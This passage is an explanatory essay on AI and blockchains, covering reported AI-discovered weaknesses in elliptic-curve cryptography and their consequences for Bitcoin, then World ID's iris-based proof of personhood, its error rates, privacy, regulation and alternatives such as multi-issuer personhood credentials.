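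The fact that AI is probabilistic and cryptography is deterministic doesn't support Srinivasan's argument either. A model can guess wrongly a thousand times while looking for a better method, as long as it can test each guess. Once it finds one, an ordinary program can run that method without any doubt about whether the answer is right. Srinivasan did add that someone might overcome these limits by combining AI's intuition with the exact logic of ordinary computers, and that caveat has held up better than his use of the word "provably".

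On 7 October 2026, a day after OpenAI released hundreds of new mathematical results, the Ethereum Foundation researcher Justin Drake told the crypto industry to prepare for AI to break ECDSA, the older of Bitcoin's two signature schemes, "in the worst case in months not years". Drake used "break" to mean recovering a private key in, say, a week on a large cluster of existing chips, as Torpey (2026) reported in *Cryptographers Urgently Debating Whether AI Could Break Bitcoin's Security 'in Months'*. He had no attack to show, but he found it suspicious that OpenAI had published so little on cryptography and suspected the US government had intervened.

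Yehuda Lindell, who runs cryptography at Coinbase, answered that there was "no evidence whatsoever" of a break. He argued that a model's ability to prove hard theorems does not show that hard problems are easy. Rob Hamilton, who heads a bitcoin custody firm, asked which part of the mathematics was supposed to be weakening. According to Stone (2026), in *Could AI Crack Bitcoin's Locks?*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin took the risk seriously but advised against rushing to move coins, because he had lost more to botched moves than to hackers.

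On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move quickly to new cryptography, and disclosed that AI companies had found something affecting systems in use. It told operators to look for, among other things, elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, two large ones. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from this list that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since a quantum attack would not be an urgent threat without a big advance in quantum machines.

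The security researcher Steven Bellovin reached a similar view in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), and noted that RSA, an older system based on factoring large numbers, seemed to have survived. Others were less sure. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, pointed out that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each type, so an algorithm left off the list isn't necessarily insecure. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed on the discovery and told people to assume it also affected RSA, in a post that Tsai (2026) reprinted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

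Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI then said in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm, withheld their methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Two days later The New York Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the flaw is in elliptic-curve cryptography. Anthropic found the flaw in October and OpenAI largely reproduced the finding in November, according to a summary of the report in TMTPost's *Anthropic和OpenAI被曝发现椭圆曲线密码学漏洞*.

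Anthropic therefore made its discovery no more than about three weeks before or after Lindell's reply. Lindell was right that there was no public evidence, and Drake seems to have been right about where the trouble would come from. But Drake's test was recovering a private key in a week, and nobody has publicly done that. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026) also cautions that the finding doesn't establish a breach of Bitcoin.

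So far there are only rumours about how much weaker the curves are. In *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*, int08h (2026) noted that no public paper described the problem as of 4 December. Cook (2026) gives the most specific version in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, which is that breaking an *N*-bit curve may take about 2^(*N*/3) steps instead of 2^(*N*/2). For a 256-bit curve, that would cut the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2⁸⁵. Bitcoin's miners computed roughly 10²¹ hashes a second in 2025. At that rate, 2¹²⁸ steps would take eleven billion years and 2⁸⁵ would take eleven hours. Mining machines can only compute hashes, so no one could use them to attack the curve. Cook estimates that the energy for an attack would cost around $100 million, give or take a factor of ten.

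Bitcoin uses a 256-bit curve called secp256k1, which is not one of those Valsorda discussed. The rumoured method would work on Bitcoin's curve if it works on curves in general, but Bitcoin may be safe if the method exploits some peculiarity of particular curves. The reporting so far suggests that the method is general. Drake now advises people with less than $10 million to wait, which makes sense if stealing their money would cost more than the thief would gain.

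### Bitcoin after a break

Bitcoin relies on hashes as well as signatures, and a flaw in elliptic curves would not affect the hashes. Hashes fix the order of the blocks, so the photographer's entry would keep its date. Her old signature would also remain good evidence if the block was made before anyone could forge such signatures. A signed file on her laptop, with no independent date, would lose much of its value because someone could have forged the signature after the flaw was found. This difference is a better argument for putting records on a blockchain than any Srinivasan gives.

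The balances he thinks AI can't fake would be less secure. A thief who worked out a private key could sign a valid payment to himself. Every computer on the network would accept it, and the blockchain would record the coins as his, as its rules require.

The users who vote on Ethereum's blocks sign their votes with pairing-based cryptography, which is also on the NSA's list. Some zero-knowledge systems use it too, and in certain designs an attacker who recovered one secret number could forge a proof of any claim.

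Most Bitcoin addresses contain only a hash of the public key, so the key stays hidden until the owner first spends from the address. Drake therefore told large holders to move their coins to new addresses, and to send the remaining balance to another new address with each payment. An attack that takes a week is too slow to intercept a payment that goes through in an hour. But Stone reports that about 6.26 million bitcoins, 31% of the supply, are at addresses whose public keys are already visible. About 4.33 million of those are exposed only because people reused an address after spending from it.

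The lasting remedy is *post-quantum* cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. It should also help here because it uses different mathematics, and Anthropic and OpenAI say their findings do not affect the US standards for it. The new methods still depend on unproved assumptions. Signatures built only from hashes are the most cautious choice, though Lindell observed that hash functions have failed more often than elliptic curves.

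Anthropic and OpenAI plan to switch their own systems by the middle of 2027. Their managers can order the change, but Bitcoin has no one in charge, so its developers, miners, exchanges and wallet makers all have to agree on it. The last major upgrade, Taproot, took nearly four years from proposal to use, and BIP-360, a proposal to protect Bitcoin against quantum computers, was still a draft in October. Each block would also hold fewer payments, because a signature and public key under the ML-DSA standard take up nearly forty times as much room as a Schnorr signature and its key. Haseeb Qureshi of the investment firm Dragonfly has suggested adding a hash-based backup signature in advance, which the network could switch on in an emergency.

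Even after an upgrade, owners would have to move their coins themselves. Researchers at the University of Kent calculated in 2024 that this would take at least 76 days if the network did nothing else. Investors have noticed the danger, and bitcoin was at a two-year low on 3 December, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Prince*.

Some owners will never move their coins, because they have died or lost their keys. About 1.7 million bitcoins are at very old addresses with visible public keys, and many of them probably belonged to Satoshi Nakamoto. In 2025 the developer Jameson Lopp and others proposed that the network eventually refuse old-style signatures, which would freeze any coins that hadn't been moved by then. This would prevent the first person to run the attack from taking those coins, but it would also mean that a majority could stop an owner who turned up late from spending them, even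 with the right private key.

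## Proof of personhood: the proposals of a16z crypto and World

Anyone can make a private key, and a program can make a million of them in minutes. A thousand eyewitness reports with valid signatures may therefore come from a thousand people or from one AI. *Proof of personhood* is meant to distinguish these cases by providing evidence that an account belongs to a human who holds no other account in the same system.

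The crypto arm of a16z, which Dixon runs, has made proof of personhood central to its case for blockchains. Its essay *AI needs crypto* argues that fraudsters could always hire a voice actor or fake a phone call, but AI has made it cheap to do so thousands of times over. Most websites assume that one account means one person, and captchas can't protect that assumption for long because AI improves faster than the puzzles do. The essay proposes an identity system that makes it "easy to be one participant but persistently hard to be many", such as World ID. People get a World ID by having their irises scanned, and although the first is easy to get, a second is "almost impossible".

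a16z has money in this. TechSpot's *Sam Altman's other startup is laying off workers* (2026) lists it among the backers of the company behind World ID, and in May 2025 a16z and Bain Capital Crypto bought $135 million of World's coin.

Suppose somebody wants 10,000 fake accounts to praise a product. With AI writing the posts, the accounts cost almost nothing today. If each account needed its own credential, and people rented theirs out for $30, the bill would be $300,000. Nobody knows what the real rent would be. The $30 figure comes from *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (Buterin, 2023), which uses it as an example of what might persuade a stranger to enrol on someone else's behalf.

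A bill of $300,000 would ruin most spammers, but a government that wanted to sway an election could easily pay it. The cost per account also falls with reuse, so someone who used 10,000 credentials on each of a hundred websites would pay only 30 cents an account. And the scheme does nothing to stop a fraudster who needs only one account. A man who clones a daughter's voice to ask her parents for money can open the account with his own ID.

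### How World ID works

World launched in 2023 as Worldcoin. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded it, and the company Tools for Humanity develops it. The company's best-known product is the Orb, a ball-shaped camera that scans irises.

Enrolment begins when an app on the user's phone picks a long random number, the World ID secret, which never leaves the phone. Tools for Humanity's *Privacy Policy* (2026) explains that the user then visits an Orb, which photographs her face and eyes. Neural networks in the Orb check that she is a living person and not a picture on a screen.

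The Orb then computes an *iris code*, a string of ones and zeros that describes the texture of the iris. Two photographs of the same eye always differ slightly, but their iris codes are similar, so software can compare two codes by counting the digits that differ. This wouldn't work with ordinary hashes, because the hashes of two slightly different photographs have nothing in common. Iris codes from two different people differ in about half their digits. In a test described in WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, a copy of part of World's white paper, codes from the same eye differed in less than 20% of their digits, even when noise had ruined an image.

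World then has to check whether she has enrolled before, preferably without keeping a database of everyone's eyes. It uses *secret sharing*, which splits a number into pieces that mean nothing separately. One simple way to split a number *x* among three computers is to pick a random number *a* and give them *x* + *a*, *x* + 2*a* and *x* + 3*a*, keeping only the remainders after division by some large prime. Any single piece is consistent with every possible *x*, but two pieces are enough to work out *a* and then *x*. The computers in World's system compare the pieces of her code with the pieces of everyone else's and report only whether there is a match. The blockchain engineering company Nethermind and three universities run these computers. Tools for Humanity and the World Foundation run none, according to Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships*.

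If there is no match, the hash of her World ID secret goes on a public list. The Orb sends the photographs and the iris code to her phone and deletes its own copies.

When a website later asks whether she is human, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof that it holds the secret behind one of the hashes on the list, without revealing which. (World ID's proofs have relied on pairings, so the weaknesses AI has found in elliptic curves might affect them too.) The phone also sends a *nullifier*, which is roughly a hash of her secret and the name of the site. If she tries to open a second account there, her phone sends the same nullifier and the site can refuse. Each site receives a different nullifier, so two sites can't compare nullifiers to discover that they share a customer, though they may recognise her by other means.

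Only the list and World's coin need a blockchain. WorldDAO's *Worldcoin Protocol*, a copy of the white paper, describes the Orb as "the only trusted component" in this kind of verification. That requires a lot of trust, because a blockchain can't check whether a hash on the list came from a real eye, which is the oracle problem again. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* reported that Tools for Humanity was the only distributor of Orbs but hoped to let others issue IDs eventually. Under its current policy, other companies can build Orbs.

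Users can also get a World ID without an Orb by verifying themselves with a selfie or a government document, and each website chooses which level it requires, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). In 2023, Buterin expected that checks using ordinary phone cameras might work for only another year or two.

### Telling a billion people apart

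A phone compares its owner's face with one stored face, but World compares each newcomer with everyone already enrolled, so even very rare mistakes add up. The expected number of false matches for a newcomer is the number of people enrolled times the false-match rate. With a billion people enrolled, a rate of one in a million gives 1,000 false matches, and the system would turn away practically every honest newcomer. A rate of one in a trillion gives 0.001, so it would turn away about one in a thousand.

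World gets from the first rate to the second by using both eyes. If each eye gives a false match once in a million comparisons, and the two eyes err independently, both will do so together once in a trillion. The disadvantage is that someone who comes back for a second ID will succeed if either eye fails to match. WorldDAO gives per-eye error rates for three systems, from which the rest of this table follows:

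| System | False-match rate, one eye | False-match rate, both eyes | Expected false matches with a billion enrolled | Chance that a returning person gets a second ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World's cautious early estimate | 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion | 0.001 | 1% |
| John Daugman's published system | 1.1 in 10 million | 1.2 in 100 trillion | 0.000012 | 0.03% |
| NEC's system | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 trillion | 0.0000001 | 9% |

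World's white paper put its performance close to Daugman's. If that is right, World has wrongly turned away about two people among its first 18 million, and would turn away about 6,000 on the way to a billion. a16z's "almost impossible" is also fair, at least for someone who simply walks up to the Orb again. These numbers would be too optimistic if errors in the two eyes were correlated, for instance because of bad lighting.

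Daugman, who invented the iris code, objects to multiplying a fixed error rate by the size of the database, because the operator can require a closer match as the database grows. By his figures in the University of Cambridge's *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches*, software that treats two codes as the same eye when up to 33% of their digits differ makes one false match in 4 million comparisons. Lowering the limit to 29% reduces that to one in 13 billion. But a stricter limit also makes the software more likely to miss someone who has already enrolled.

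*Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity* (Daugman, 2023) treats the chance of a false match anywhere in a population as a version of the birthday problem, in which 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday more likely than not. If the false match rate is one in a trillion per comparison, a false match somewhere becomes likely at about 1.2 million people, although each newcomer's own risk is still only about one in a million. A few mistakes are tolerable if the people affected can appeal. India's Aadhaar identity system has enrolled more than 1.3 billion people using irises, fingerprints and photographs, so biometrics can work at this scale.

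### Privacy and the regulators

Buterin published his essay on the day World launched, and named four main risks: privacy, access, central control of the hardware, and security.

World has largely dealt with his privacy worry. In 2023 it kept whole iris codes on a central server, and anyone with access to the database who secretly scanned a person's eye could find out whether that person had enrolled. Buterin thought this acceptable but suggested splitting the codes among several computers, which World has since done. The protection still depends on who runs the computers. *Private Iris Recognition with High-Performance FHE* (2026) points out that in the version World introduced in 2024, one operator alone would learn nothing, but two working together could recover the data. A hacker who broke into two of the computers could presumably do the same.

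Regulators and courts in several countries have restricted World. Spain and Portugal temporarily stopped its scans in March 2024, and Hong Kong ordered it to stop in May. South Korea fined it about $800,000 in September. In January 2025 Brazil barred it from paying people for scans, reasoning that money could distort their consent, and in May 2025 a Kenyan court ordered it to delete the data it had collected there. In April 2026, Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren't buying it* still listed all six, along with Germany, as places where World faced a ban or enforcement. World still operates in the United States.

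The German case matters most for the design. The data protection authority in Bavaria, which leads the supervision of World in the European Union, ordered it in December 2024 to let people delete their iris data. But someone who deleted every trace of her iris could enrol again as a new person. World appealed, arguing that the pieces it keeps are anonymous, so the right to deletion doesn't cover them. No single operator can tell whose piece it holds, but the operators' computers together can recognise someone who returns to an Orb, and World needs them to. A regulator who insisted on complete deletion would make it impossible for any system of this kind to ensure that each person enrols only once.

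### Bad Orbs and borrowed eyes

On access, Buterin noted that the world had billions of smartphones and only a few hundred Orbs. World can fix this by making more, and in 2025 it planned up to 7,500 for the United States alone. But more Orbs, and especially more manufacturers, would add to his third worry, because one dishonest or hacked manufacturer could create any number of fake identities.

His remedy was to inspect Orbs regularly and let each ID holder prove which Orb had enrolled her, so that the network could cancel every ID from a bad Orb. That would limit the damage, but somebody would need the power to cancel thousands of IDs at once, including those of honest people whom a bad Orb had enrolled. That power is hard to reconcile with a16z crypto's promise that users, not gatekeepers, will control their identities.

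Security is the most serious of the four, because an attacker doesn't have to fool the Orb. Buterin heard from the World team, and from a rival project that checks people by video, that neither was seeing many deepfake attacks. Hiring poor people to enrol was easier. A worker looks into the Orb while showing it the buyer's code instead of her own, and the buyer gets a valid ID.

Buterin proposed letting people enrol again and cancel their old ID. A buyer would then have little reason to pay, since the seller could cancel the ID the next day. This only works if sellers know about the option and have an Orb nearby. World has also added a face check, in which the phone compares a selfie with the photographs the Orb took. This makes it harder to sell an ID outright, but someone who rents out an ID can take the selfie whenever the customer asks. Buterin accepted that cancelling IDs wouldn't stop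 renting either.

Coercion is a worse problem. A government could scan travellers at the border and keep the IDs, or ban independent Orbs so that nobody could enrol again. *The Orb's Eye*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, warns that whoever controls the Orbs could track people across borders. With World's current design, they would need more than the public list, which doesn't connect IDs with names or eyes. But an official can order someone to unlock her phone. Buterin suggested that people should have to speak a phrase aloud to enrol, which would make secret scanning difficult, and that the network should disable Orbs used for coercion. He admitted that outright prevention would be "quite tough".

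By June 2025 he had become more doubtful about the goal. According to Biometric Update, he argued in a new essay that zero-knowledge proofs don't remove all the dangers of giving each person exactly one identity. Many people now keep one account under their own name and another for, say, discussing an illness or criticising their employer. A website that allows only one account per person would make them choose between the two.

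### Altman on both sides

Altman co-founded a company that offers to distinguish people from AI, and he also runs one of the companies that make this difficult. In TechSpot's view, this connection has made it harder to persuade people to hand over their biometric data. Altman and his co-founder, Alex Blania, addressed a privacy conference in April 2025. Biometric Update's *World puzzled by lack of public trust in massive technology corporations* summarised their main answer as being that people would stop worrying once everybody used World, which does not help someone deciding whether to join.

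*Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) quotes a better reply from Tiago Sada, the chief product officer of Tools for Humanity: "you don't have to give Sam or any of us your photo". Altman's motives don't affect whether the cryptography works. Outsiders can read the published code, but they have more trouble checking that the Orb in front of them runs it.

The stronger objection is that World could concentrate power. a16z crypto itself warns that "whoever controls identity effectively controls participation". If World reached its goal, much of the internet might depend on hardware from a company co-founded by the head of a leading AI lab. Anyone who shares Thiel's fear that AI gives a few people too much power should find that uncomfortable, even if the list of users is on a blockchain.

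### The record so far

World is a long way from having that much power. It had verified nearly 18 million people with Orbs by April 2026, under 2% of its goal of a billion, according to InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026). At its average pace since launch, it would need more than a century to reach the goal. a16z crypto conceded in an earlier essay, *AI x crypto crossovers*, that few uses of proof of personhood had reached a meaningful scale. It expected each website that accepts an ID to make the ID more useful, which would attract more users and then more websites.

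In June 2026 Tools for Humanity, which had more than 500 employees, began laying people off. Its security chief and its head of legal and privacy had already left. In July the World Foundation raised $52 million by selling coins that buyers can't resell for twelve months. Dina (2026) reported in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* that Pantera Capital led the sale.

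World has also turned towards business customers. In October it announced that Zoom and several financial firms, including Bain Capital and VanEck, would adopt its technology. Verified people on a Zoom call get a blue badge, and the financial firms will keep Orbs in their offices to enrol staff. (Bain Capital's crypto arm had bought coins in the July sale, so not all of this demand is independent.)

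Deepfake fraud is a real problem for World to solve. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call on which the other participants were deepfakes of colleagues. The employee needed to know whether the man on the screen was really the finance director, and it wouldn't have mattered if the director had a second World ID. A company already knows its own staff and can give each of them a private key without comparing their eyes with those of 18 million other people. So the October deals are evidence that firms will pay for protection against deepfakes, but only weak evidence for a16z's argument about crowds of fake accounts.

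World also lets people delegate their proof to an AI agent, so that a website can see that a verified human is behind the agent. A shop could then offer one free trial per person, however many agents that person runs. This is a sensible use of a uniqueness check, but it means that a valid proof can come from an agent with no human at the keyboard. Even without delegation, a proof was poor evidence that a human wrote the text, since a verified user could paste it in from a chatbot.

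### Credentials from many issuers

*Personhood credentials*, a paper published in August 2024, proposed a less ambitious design. Its 32 authors include Steven Adler, then at OpenAI; Eddy Lazzarin of a16z crypto; and others from Microsoft, Harvard and Oxford. By their definition, a personhood credential system "does not need to be global or biometrics-based", according to the abstract reprinted in a16z crypto's *On AI & personhood credentials*.

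Many organisations could issue these credentials. A tax office could give one to each taxpayer, and a company like World could give one to each person it scanned. Each issuer would allow only one credential per person, and zero-knowledge proofs would stop websites and issuers from tracking the holder. The design doesn't require a blockchain, because an issuer could use an ordinary web page to publish the data needed to check its credentials.

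With several issuers, a person can hold several credentials. If a website accepts ten issuers, someone who wants 10,000 fake accounts needs the help of at least 1,000 people instead of 10,000. This limit is weaker than World's, but recruiting 1,000 people is still hard, and the system doesn't require comparing the eyes of a billion people. People could also keep a few separate identities, which partly addresses Buterin's later concern. He too favours a mix of identity systems over a single one.

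Governments already know who most of their citizens are, and EU countries have to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026, so official credentials could soon reach far more people than Orbs do. But a government could refuse a credential to a dissident or invent a million citizens for a propaganda campaign, and millions of people have no official papers. Websites would have to decide which governments to trust. A blockchain couldn't force an issuer to add someone to its list, though it could make it obvious if the issuer removed her later.
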